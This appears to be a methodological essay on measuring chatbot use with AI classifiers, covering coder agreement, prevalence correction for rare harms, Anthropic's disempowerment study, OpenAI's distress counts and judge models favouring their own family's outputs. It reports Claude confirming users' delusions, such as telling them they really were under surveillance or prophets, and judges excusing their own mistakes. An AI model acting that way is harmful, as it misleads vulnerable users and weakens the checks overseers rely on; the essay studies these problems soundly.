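Comparing a model with a majority vote also makes it look better relative to human coders than it is. Suppose a category covers half of all conversations, and each coder labels 90% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. Two such coders agree with each other 82% of the time. An equally accurate model also agrees with any one of them 82% of the time, but it agrees with the majority of three coders 88% of the time, because the vote removes many individual mistakes. In the study by Shah and colleagues, GPT-4 had this advantage, but the two annotators did not, because the researchers compared their labels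 directly with each other.

In the same example, a model that made no mistakes would agree with each coder 90% of the time, more often than the coders agree with each other. So human agreement isn't really a ceiling, and a model that exceeds it isn't necessarily overfitted or copying anyone. A model that only matches it may still be less accurate than a person. If the coders and the model all take the word "explain" as a sign that someone wants to learn, they will agree very well but make the same mistake.

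Overall agreement can hide poor agreement on a single category. In the advice study, the model labelled 14 of the 100 requests "information and news". One annotator agreed with four of those labels, and the other used the category only once. For "relational and emotional" requests, one annotator agreed with 13 of the model's 14 labels. The kappa of 0.61 for the whole taxonomy therefore understates how well the model identifies "relational and emotional" requests and badly overstates how well it identifies "information and news" requests. Companies mostly publish percentages for individual categories, so they should publish the agreement for each category too.

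### When the experts disagree

Some disagreements come from a vague definition, which should then be clarified. Shah and colleagues had a senior researcher review every disagreement with the annotators, settle on a label and write down a rule for similar cases. They then tested the rules on new conversations. This matters because people who have just argued about ten examples will naturally agree on those ten.

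But the rules changed what "learning" meant. The researchers decided that labels should rest on evidence in the log, so the category covered only people whose wish to learn was visible in the text. That definition is easier to apply, but it leaves out anyone who was studying for an exam and didn't mention it.

Even with the new rules, the human majority labelled 12 conversations as learning that GPT-4 labelled as information retrieval. Shah and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's labels were better here, because the people were still speculating about users' purposes. That is a good point, and it means a mismatch with human labels isn't always the model's mistake. They also ran GPT-4 on the same conversations five times and found its labels very consistent, with a Fleiss' kappa (which measures agreement among more than two sets of labels) of 0.85. This is weaker evidence for the labels, because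 a model can give the same wrong label every time.

The two sets of labels give slightly different results. Information retrieval made up 43% of the conversations and learning 34% under the human majority labels, compared with 48% and 29% under GPT-4's labels.

Sometimes two annotators measure different things. Annotators in the advice study also judged whether a chatbot had given the user a direct answer, so that the study could test whether people who write long messages with little information get fewer direct answers than others.

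| Who labelled the replies | Direct answers to ordinary requests | Direct answers to long, vague requests |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 92% | 93% |
| Annotator B | 100% | 43% |
| Model | 40% | 20% |

Annotator B's labels showed a huge drop in direct answers, while annotator A's showed none. The model's labels also showed a drop, but they included fewer than half as many direct answers to ordinary requests as either person's. According to the study, annotator A had read the definition loosely. When A relabelled the replies under the strict definition, the kappa with the model rose from −0.02, no better than chance, to 0.33. The study says its finding holds for both annotators, but A's original labels don't support it for direct answers. Averaging the two people's labels would be a mistake, since a reply can be direct in one sense and not in the other. The researchers would do better to pick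 one sense, name the measure after it and have both people label everything again.

Other disagreements remain even when the definition is clear and the labelling is careful. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, for instance, presumably differed in part over what good care is. A majority vote gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous verdict. Suppose three clinicians review 1,000 conversations for signs of a crisis. All three flag 10 of them, exactly two flag another 10, and only one flags a further 30. A majority vote gives a rate of 2%, but the rate is 1% if all three must agree and 5% if one is enough. A company that publishes only the majority rate hides this range, which it could report in one more sentence.

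Annotators' confidence can help locate the difficult cases. In the advice study, the model matched annotator A's topic 89% of the time when A felt confident, 66% when A was moderately sure, and 41% when A was unsure. If a category consists mostly of borderline conversations, its estimated share is likely to be unreliable even when overall agreement looks fine. A company could have people rate their confidence in a sample from each category and report wider margins of error for categories where confidence is low.

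### Checking labels against outside facts

Agreement between human coders can't show that a label is true of the user, because the coders and the model all read the same text. If a student pastes in a spreadsheet and everyone takes it for office work, the mistake won't lower the kappa. To catch this kind of mistake, researchers need information from outside the conversation.

As part of Anthropic's research pilot, METR is studying how much time people save with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It used Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. To check Claude's estimates, METR compared them with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic (2026) reports that the two were correlated and concludes that AI can estimate time "reasonably well", but gives no correlation coefficient.

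A correlation shows that Claude tends to give longer estimates for longer tasks, but not that the estimates are right on average. Suppose Claude always guesses twice the true time. If a task takes an hour without AI, 40 minutes with an old model and 30 minutes with a new one, Claude would estimate 120, 80 and 60 minutes.

| | True time without AI: 60 minutes | Claude's guess: 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|
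| Speedup with the old model | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| Speedup with the new model | 2 times | 4 times |
| New model compared with old | 1.33 times as fast | 1.33 times as fast |

If Claude's guesses were all twice the true times, they would be perfectly correlated with the true times, but any claim about how much time people save would be wrong by a factor of two. Comparisons between models would still hold. METR's preliminary finding is a comparison of this kind, about how much faster newer models are than older ones. It could still be wrong if people give newer models harder tasks and Claude exaggerates more on hard tasks. The check is also most informative about tasks like those in the developer study, and Claude Code users may bring quite different ones.

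For another study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model sort sessions into nine modes of work and compared the labels with automatic records of whether any lines of code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had such changes. Because the records are independent of the model's labels, this agreement makes a high error rate for that label unlikely. Some of the mismatches may not be errors, since a person can spend an hour trying to change code without succeeding.

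The 90% figure would be weaker evidence if most sessions with other labels also changed some code. It also doesn't show how many coding sessions the model put in another category. A record of changed lines does little to check a label like "planning or exploring", which depends on what the person was trying to do.

When no outside record exists, researchers can create a known answer by editing conversations. The advice study tested six measures of how people phrase requests this way. The researchers first wrote down their predictions. A separate model, given only plain descriptions of the intended changes, then edited real requests, for example by adding two sentences of personal background or replacing vague wishes with checkable ones. The scores met 20 of 24 criteria, which supported the names of five measures and contradicted the sixth. Human reviewers would probably not have caught the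 bad name, because it had seemed sensible to the people who chose it. Anthropic could test a facet such as "does the assistant flatter the user?" the same way, by adding flattery to some replies in a public dataset and removing it from others.

For claims about how people feel, the best available outside evidence is usually what they say when asked. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published in December, reports on a survey of Claude users. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers with records of how they used Claude. People rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. These ratings had almost no relation to how much people used Claude, but a clearer relation to how deliberately they used AI.

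This study gives a company little support for treating long hours on its chatbot as a sign of either happiness or unhappiness. It also doesn't test whether Claude labels emotional conversations correctly. To test this, Anthropic would have to compare the labels on a person's conversations with that person's answers. It could then find out, for instance, whether people with many "affective" conversations are lonelier than others, which its 2025 study could not show.

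The contrast between how much and how deliberately people use AI may also partly reflect how each was measured. People reported their own deliberate use and wellbeing, while the amount of use comes from Anthropic's records. The strongest correlation with deliberate use was 0.36, for self-knowledge, according to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study. Someone who likes to give a good account of themselves may claim both self-control and self-knowledge, which would raise that correlation without affecting the one with hours of use.

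Anthropic had Claude read interviews with the study's participants and score their attitudes to AI, and Claude labeled 80% of them positive, 15% neutral and about 6% negative, as Huxiu reports. Matching survey answers to usage records doesn't make those scores more accurate. The simplest check would be to ask the same people directly what they think of AI and compare their answers with Claude's scores.

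## How rare harms are counted with an imperfect classifier

Human coding of a few hundred conversations can show that a classifier is usually right, but that isn't enough to count a rare harm. Two rates describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of all other conversations that it leaves unflagged. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations involve the harm, a prevalence of 0.1%, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90%.

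| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.95% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 999 | 50 |
| Share of all conversations flagged | 1.09% | 0.14% |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 64% |

With 99% specificity, a company that published the flagged share would overstate the harm elevenfold. With 99.95%, it would still overstate it by 40%.

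Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the flagged share is too high on average whenever the true share is below

$$\frac{1 - Sp}{(1 - Sp) + (1 - Se)}$$

where $Se$ is sensitivity and $Sp$ is specificity. This threshold is about 9% for the first classifier and 0.5% for the second, so raw counts of rare harms will usually be too high. Pinterest faces the same problem when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that the company tunes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false alarms.

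### Correcting the flagged share

If the error rates are known, simple algebra removes the bias. The earlier formula for the flagged share adds the real cases that the classifier finds to its false alarms. Solving it for the true share $p$, with $q$ as the flagged share, gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For the classifier with 99% specificity, this is $(0.01089 + 0.99 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 - 1)$, or 0.1%, which is the right answer.

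It comes out right because the example supplies the exact error rates. A company has to estimate them from human labels, and small mistakes in specificity have large effects:

| Error rates the company uses | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% (correct) | 0.10% |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 99% | 0.11% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99.1% | 0.21% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 98.9% | −0.01% |

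Being wrong about sensitivity by ten percentage points hardly matters here, while being wrong about specificity by a tenth of a point doubles the answer or makes it negative. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their margin of error. If the classifier labels $n$ conversations, and people check it on $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful ones, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

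$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

When $p$ is tiny, the middle term dominates unless $m_0$ is huge. Labelling millions more conversations with the model shrinks only the first term. With 1,000 harmless conversations checked by hand, the estimate of 0.1% would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

The human labels also have to suit the conversations the company wants to count. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of conversations changes, if the judge's errors depend only on the true label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that assumption on two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, $Se + Sp - 1$ was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. In one of these comparisons, applying the same error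 rates to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. A company takes the same risk if it measures its classifier's error rates on one set of conversations and uses them to correct a count from another.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the estimated false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, a useful rule of thumb for chatbot studies too.

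### Anthropic's disempowerment study

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how often conversations with Claude might undermine people's judgement. It defines someone as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

A chat log rarely reveals any of this. If someone asks Claude to write a breakup message, the log doesn't show whether the message expresses what they want. The researchers therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly lead to such an outcome. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates the potential for harm even if the doctor uses it well.

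They took 1,499,397 random Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233, about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on three forms of disempowerment potential. Anthropic gives the approximate rates as shares of all the conversations:

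| Form | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

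Opus also rated four circumstances that might make disempowerment more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence and treating Claude as an authority. Of the severe ratings, vulnerability was the most common, at about one conversation in 300. Conversations with higher ratings were generally more likely to have moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Such potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

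The researchers grouped descriptions of the conversations. In some groups, Claude told people that they really were under surveillance, or that they really were prophets. In others, it wrote people's romantic messages for them and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Users mostly asked for this kind of help and seldom objected.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs that people had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. They think these rates are probably lower bounds, since most people don't come back to report what happened. That is plausible, but it is true only if missed cases outnumber false alarms. The researchers refined these prompts on a handful of positive examples, which is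 too few to measure a false-alarm rate this low.

"Severe" can also mean less than readers might expect. Anthropic's summary describes severe disempowerment as a state in which someone's autonomous judgement is "fundamentally compromised". Its example of severe reality distortion is Claude confirming a worried user's self-diagnosis without caveats. That's a bad answer, but it may not have compromised the user's judgement. The rate of 1 in 1,300 is better understood as a rate of seriously misleading replies.

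### Whether the human check supports rates this low

For the human check, the researchers selected 50 English-language conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, oversampling those an early classifier had rated severe. One person rated each conversation on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

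The 96% shows that Opus and a person have a broadly similar sense of severity, but it is weak evidence for the severe rates, because a conversation that the person rated moderate and Opus rated severe counts toward the 96%. Moderate action distortion was about 50 times as common as severe, so if Opus rated one in fifty moderate conversations as severe, those alone would produce a severe rate of about 1 in 6,000. Sharma and colleagues found action distortion harder to classify than most of the other scales.

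Specificity is the bigger problem. The rate of severe reality distortion, 0.076%, corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. Haiku's filter greatly limits false alarms, because Opus read only the 110,233 conversations that passed it. But if Opus wrongly rated 1% of those as severe, the roughly 1,100 false alarms would account for almost all of the 1,140. Pinterest's rule of thumb calls for a correction at about 114 false alarms, or one per thousand conversations that Opus read.

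Showing that the false-alarm rate is below one in a thousand would require checking about 3,000 harmless conversations and finding no false alarms. Even if all 50 conversations in Anthropic's sample had been harmless and Opus had rated none of them severe, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 6%.

The sample also came from a different population. In a separate test, Haiku's filter let through about 22% of the conversations that users had rated, three times the share it let through in ordinary traffic. Opus may make different mistakes on the two sets. In that test, the filter also dropped about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one form of disempowerment potential. Adding those back would raise the 0.076% estimate only to about 0.086%, so these misses affect it much less than false alarms might.

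The results include some false alarms. Opus was supposed to flag users who treated Claude as an authority, but it also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". This may help explain why severe cases of treating Claude as an authority are more common than moderate ones in Anthropic's chart. One group of users classified as moderately vulnerable consisted mostly of people writing long roleplays about characters in crisis, though a couple also mentioned their own distress.

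The published margins of error, such as 0.045% to 0.052% for false beliefs that people had adopted, account only for chance in which conversations were sampled, not for the classifiers' mistakes. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge these mistakes and warn against treating the results as high-precision estimates. Even so, they calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

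The study gives good reason to think that such conversations exist and are concentrated in personal topics, but it can't show whether severe cases occur in 1 in 1,300 conversations or several times less often. The evidence for the reported increase between late 2024 and late 2025 is weaker still, because it comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and both the raters and the Claude models changed during the year.

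### OpenAI's counts of people in distress

OpenAI's October 2025 post has estimates for psychosis and emotional reliance as well as for suicide:

| What the conversation shows | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

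The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. With 700 to 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be roughly 500,000 people.

OpenAI explains in a footnote that "we have to tolerate some false positives" to get useful recall. The post doesn't report the classifier's precision or recall, or whether OpenAI subtracted the false positives from its counts.

False alarms distort a count of people more than a count of messages, because each message is another chance to flag its sender by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 20,000 harmless messages, someone who sends 25 messages a week has about a 0.12% chance of at least one false flag. That is higher than OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. In practice, the mistakes would probably be concentrated among fewer people, such as novelists who often write about mental illness.

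OpenAI's figures are weak evidence that isolated mistakes aren't the main explanation. In 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million users sent 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 25 each per week. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.07% of users send them, each flagged user sends three or four flagged messages a week. If the flags were scattered false alarms, most flagged users would have only one. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sources, and it can't rule out repeated false alarms from users such as novelists.

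The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which doesn't support these counts. If they rated half the replies desirable, that agreement would be a kappa of only about 0.4 to 0.5. The post doesn't report how often clinicians agree on whether a user shows signs of psychosis, and that rate could be higher or lower. OpenAI does say it reviews its definitions with outside experts.

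Readers also can't combine the prevalence figures with OpenAI's test scores to estimate how many people with signs of psychosis get a bad reply. The new GPT-5 gave compliant replies in 92% of difficult mental health tests, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the tests focus on cases its existing models handled poorly, and that their error rates don't represent average traffic.

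### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

A company can correct its count without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. In prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, people label a small random sample that the model has also labelled. The researcher measures how far the model's rate is from the human rate in that sample, then subtracts the difference from the model's rate on the large dataset:

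$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)$$

The first term is the model's average label $f$ over $N$ conversations. The second is the model's average error on the $n$ conversations that have human labels $y$.

Suppose the model labels 20% of a million conversations as advice. In a random sample of 1,000, it labels 210 as advice and people label 150. The model is six percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 14%. If the model and the people disagree on 80 of the 1,000, the margin of error is about 1.7 points. The human labels alone would give 15%, with a margin of 2.2 points.

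The method doesn't require a good model, because the human labels reveal its average error whatever the cause. But a model that makes many mistakes adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how much weight, $\lambda$, to give the model:

$$\hat{p} = \text{human rate in the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{model's rate overall} - \text{model's rate in the sample})$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the model.

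Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They also show that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is as precise as any method of this kind can be. The table uses their formulas to show how many randomly chosen conversations people would need to read to measure a prevalence of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points. It assumes a sensitivity of 90% and an unlimited supply of model labels.

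| Method | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.95% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 15,400 | 15,400 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 194,000 | 11,200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 154,000 | 9,200 |
| PPI++ | 14,200 | 6,500 |

With 99% specificity, the classifier is nearly useless for counting rare harms. The best method gives it a weight of only 0.08 and saves people about a twelfth of the reading. The original method and Rogan-Gladen require at least ten times as much reading as ignoring the classifier. Even with 99.95% specificity, people would have to read thousands of conversations, almost all of them harmless.

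### Why random sampling isn't enough

Uniform random sampling uses most of the human labels on conversations from which researchers learn very little. Researchers can use labels more efficiently by sampling suspicious conversations at a higher rate, provided they know each conversation's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. A conversation with a one-in-four chance of selection, for example, counts as four.

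The classifier with 99.95% specificity flags 140 of the 100,000 conversations and misses ten real cases. Suppose it also gives each conversation a score, and eight of the ten misses are among the 2,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores.

| Group | Conversations | Real cases | Chance of selection | Weight of each case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| Not flagged, but high score | 2,000 | 8 | 1 in 4 | 4 |
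| The rest | 97,860 | 2 | 1 in 100 | 100 |

People would read about 1,620 conversations and typically find all 90 real cases in the first group, two in the second and none in the third. The estimate would be $90 + 2 \times 4$, or 98 cases, close to the true 100. A random sample of the same size would contain only one or two real cases.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a poor classifier makes this design less efficient but can't bias the result, because people make the final decision. But the sample must still include some low-scoring conversations, the third group. Otherwise, researchers will never discover a kind of harm that the classifier doesn't recognise. Pinterest adds a small constant to every item's risk score so that even the safest-looking item has some chance of selection.

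Design-based supervised learning combines this kind of sampling with the model's labels. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, give each conversation a corrected label:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is a prediction based on the model's label, $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the conversation and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the conversation's chance of being selected for labelling. If nobody labelled the conversation, the corrected label is the prediction. If the prediction is 0 but a person finds a real case in a conversation that had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, the corrected label is 100. The average of the corrected labels estimates the true share. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that methods like this need no assumptions about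 the model's mistakes, as long as the selection probabilities are known.

Egami and colleagues tested this correction on 17 existing sets of labelled texts, with 100 human labels for each. On a misinformation task, the model was right 78% of the time, but its raw count was off by nine percentage points. The correction removed almost all of that bias and left a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. But an estimate that is typically off by four points would still be useless for a harm with a prevalence of 0.1%.

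Large weights can also make results unstable. In the example above, the sample has about a 2% chance of including one of the two cases in the third group, which would double the estimate. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that design-based supervised learning did worse than prediction-powered inference at every sample size on one misinformation dataset, and suggested this kind of instability as a possible reason.

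The human labels must also be very accurate. If a harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations and readers wrongly label one harmless conversation in a thousand as harmful, the estimate from a random sample will be about twice the true rate. Having a second reader check every positive label would catch many of these mistakes. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method to human labels that contain errors.

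Privacy is the main obstacle for AI companies. These methods require every conversation to have some chance of being selected, but private conversations have none if people may read only what users choose to share. Weighting can't fix that, because the shared conversations may not resemble the private ones. Companies already let authorised staff read some private conversations to investigate abuse. If the same staff labelled a sample drawn with known probabilities, a company could publish a corrected rate without releasing any conversations. For severe reality distortion, staff could start with the roughly 1,140 conversations that Opus flagged, then add samples of those it rated lower and those that Haiku filtered out.

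## What happens when a model judges conversations held by its own family

A judge model can make different mistakes on different models' text, as Fiedler's test with biology answers showed. In AI companies' studies, the judge and the chatbot often come from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.5 rated Claude's own conversations for disempowerment potential, and Claude writes the summaries and category names in Anthropic Insights. Same-family bias is any systematic difference in how a judge treats text written by itself or by its developer's other models.

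Imagine that a user asks Claude whether a supplement is safe to take with a prescribed medicine, and Claude wrongly says yes. A Claude judge then has to decide whether the assistant misled the user. It could wrongly answer no for at least four reasons:

- It recognises the reply as its own and goes easy on it.
- The reply uses phrasing that the judge would have used too, and models tend to rate text higher when they find it predictable.
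- Both models learned the same false fact in training, so the judge sees no mistake.
- The developer trained both models to treat "check with your pharmacist" as a sufficient warning. The judge notices the mistake but doesn't count it as misleading.

The last two reasons involve no favouritism, since the judge would excuse a rival's chatbot for the same reply. But Claude is more likely than a rival to give a reply that fits Claude's false beliefs and standards, so the count for Claude would still be too low. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Attribution Bias* that developers build different norms into their models, which can lead a model to prefer its own output for reasons unrelated to who wrote it.

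### Do models favour their own answers?

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models compare summaries of news articles, and found that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it tended to prefer them. But a model that writes the best summaries should prefer its own, so later researchers have looked for ways to separate bias from quality.

One way is to ask people how good the answers are. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score all 5,364 answers. Three trained people also rated each answer. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation:

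$$\text{judge's score} = \delta + \beta \times \text{human score} + \gamma\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{relative's answer}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if not. $\delta$ captures the judge's general leniency, and $\beta$ measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings. With both accounted for, $\gamma$ is the bonus for the judge's own answers and $\lambda$ is the bonus for answers from its family.

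Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers, and those of other models in their family, higher than human ratings predicted. Two older Claude models hardly favoured their own answers, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The increases were about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, which is small but could change the order of two strong models. The human ratings were a rough standard, since agreement between raters, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the human ratings with scores from unrelated models.

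*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses outside models as its main standard. It combines the verdicts of three such models into "gold judgments", and people agreed with 74 of the 100 that were checked. These outside judges preferred Qwen2.5 72B's answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 54.5% of comparisons. Qwen preferred its own answers in 52.3%, so by that standard it did not favor itself. Without the standard, Qwen would have looked slightly biased, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in only 50.0% of comparisons.

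In the same study, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points too often, compared with 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion. AI companies probably use judges much larger than the smallest Qwen, so the lower figure is a better guide to their studies.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) comes closer to what companies do, because its 12 judges answered yes-or-no questions about one response at a time. On coding problems, a computer could check whether each program passed each test. For medical chats, the standard for correctness was a majority vote of five judges from different families.

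The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed. They calculated how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers, then divided that by how often it wrongly passed unrelated models' answers. A ratio above 1 means the judge was more lenient with its own answers.

| Judge | Coding tests | Medical chats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
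| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 |

The ratio of 20 is based on the roughly 6% of tests that GPT-5's own programs failed. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to catch. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were similarly hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest one. So this difficulty explains part of the ratio, but not most of it.

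The medical results are more relevant to studies of Claude, and more reassuring. Neither Claude judge scored itself more leniently than it scored unrelated models, while GPT-5 gave itself about four extra points out of 100. However, Haiku's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 when it was compared with models of similar quality.

### How much of the effect is guessing

A judge can also choose its own bad answer because it can't identify the better one. Someone who gets an exam question wrong will often fail to spot the right answer when shown it. Most measurements of self-preference use cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse of the two.

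Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They kept the question and the better answer, but replaced the judge's own worse answer with one from another model. If a judge is merely guessing, it should choose both worse answers equally often. Favouritism is the difference:

$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's worse answer})$$

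Three results show how much this control can change the conclusion. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62% | About 43% | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 36% | About 35% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | About 67% | −18 |

The last row comes from a rerun of the 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 chose its own worse summaries about half the time, but it chose other models' worse summaries even more often. There were only 59 such cases, though GPT-4's results were similar on a second set of news articles.

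In Roytburg and colleagues' 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. About half of the tests remained statistically significant, and the Qwen models showed the most consistent self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues don't dispute that self-preference exists, but their results suggest that earlier papers badly overstated it. The control could hide a judge's preference for its whole family if some of the replacement answers came from other models in that family.

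Either favouritism or guessing by the judge would give a company the wrong count of harmful replies. Switching to another developer's judge helps with favouritism, but if the judge is guessing because the question is hard, the company needs a more capable judge or a person.

### Recognition or familiar phrasing

Two experiments suggest that familiar phrasing explains much of the favouritism that remains. In one, Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, without changing their content much. Llama 3.1 8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 after the rewrite.

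Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that answers from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to it, per word, as other answers. When they adjusted for predictability, judges' preference for their own family's answers shrank by 61%. They caution that this doesn't prove predictability caused the preference, since a judge may find good writing easier to predict.

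A model can also pick up another family's phrasing in training. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two small open models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. The same three large models then judged the results. With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, each favoured the copy trained on its own answers, by up to 27.9% on average. At that level, a copy that won half its comparisons overall would win 64% with the related judge and 36% with the other. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as judges, the effect almost vanished.

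Li and colleagues describe this bias as hard for the judges themselves to detect, which again suggests that the cause is phrasing rather than recognition. The bias also makes it harder to find an unrelated judge, because a model from another company may have learned from Claude's output, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data to rule this out.

Other evidence suggests that recognition causes the bias. On the coding tests, Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models to guess which programs were their own. The judges' ratio was 1.88 for programs they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. Familiarity didn't explain the bias there, since judges were still easier on their own programs than on equally predictable ones from other models. Some tests show no favouritism. In a monitoring task described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026),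 a judge that shared the writer's weights never scored better on the writer's text than a judge from another family did.

The mechanism probably varies by task and model, but deleting the chatbot's name from a transcript is unlikely to help much, because the phrasing remains. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a text hardly affected its judgment, while placing the text in the model's own earlier turn made its judgment more lenient. Usage studies normally give the judge a finished transcript to read, so they should largely avoid the leniency caused by that placement.

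### From grading answers to labelling conversations

In nearly all these experiments, the judge rates how good an answer is. A judge in a usage study more often classifies conversations by topic, which depends mainly on what the user wrote. A Claude judge has no obvious way to favour Claude by filing a request under "coding" instead of "education".

Shared misunderstandings could still affect topic labels. If Claude mistakes an unfamiliar slang word for the name of a computer program, it will give the user technical help. A Claude judge may well make the same mistake and label the conversation as technical support. A judge from another family might notice that the user was asking about something else.

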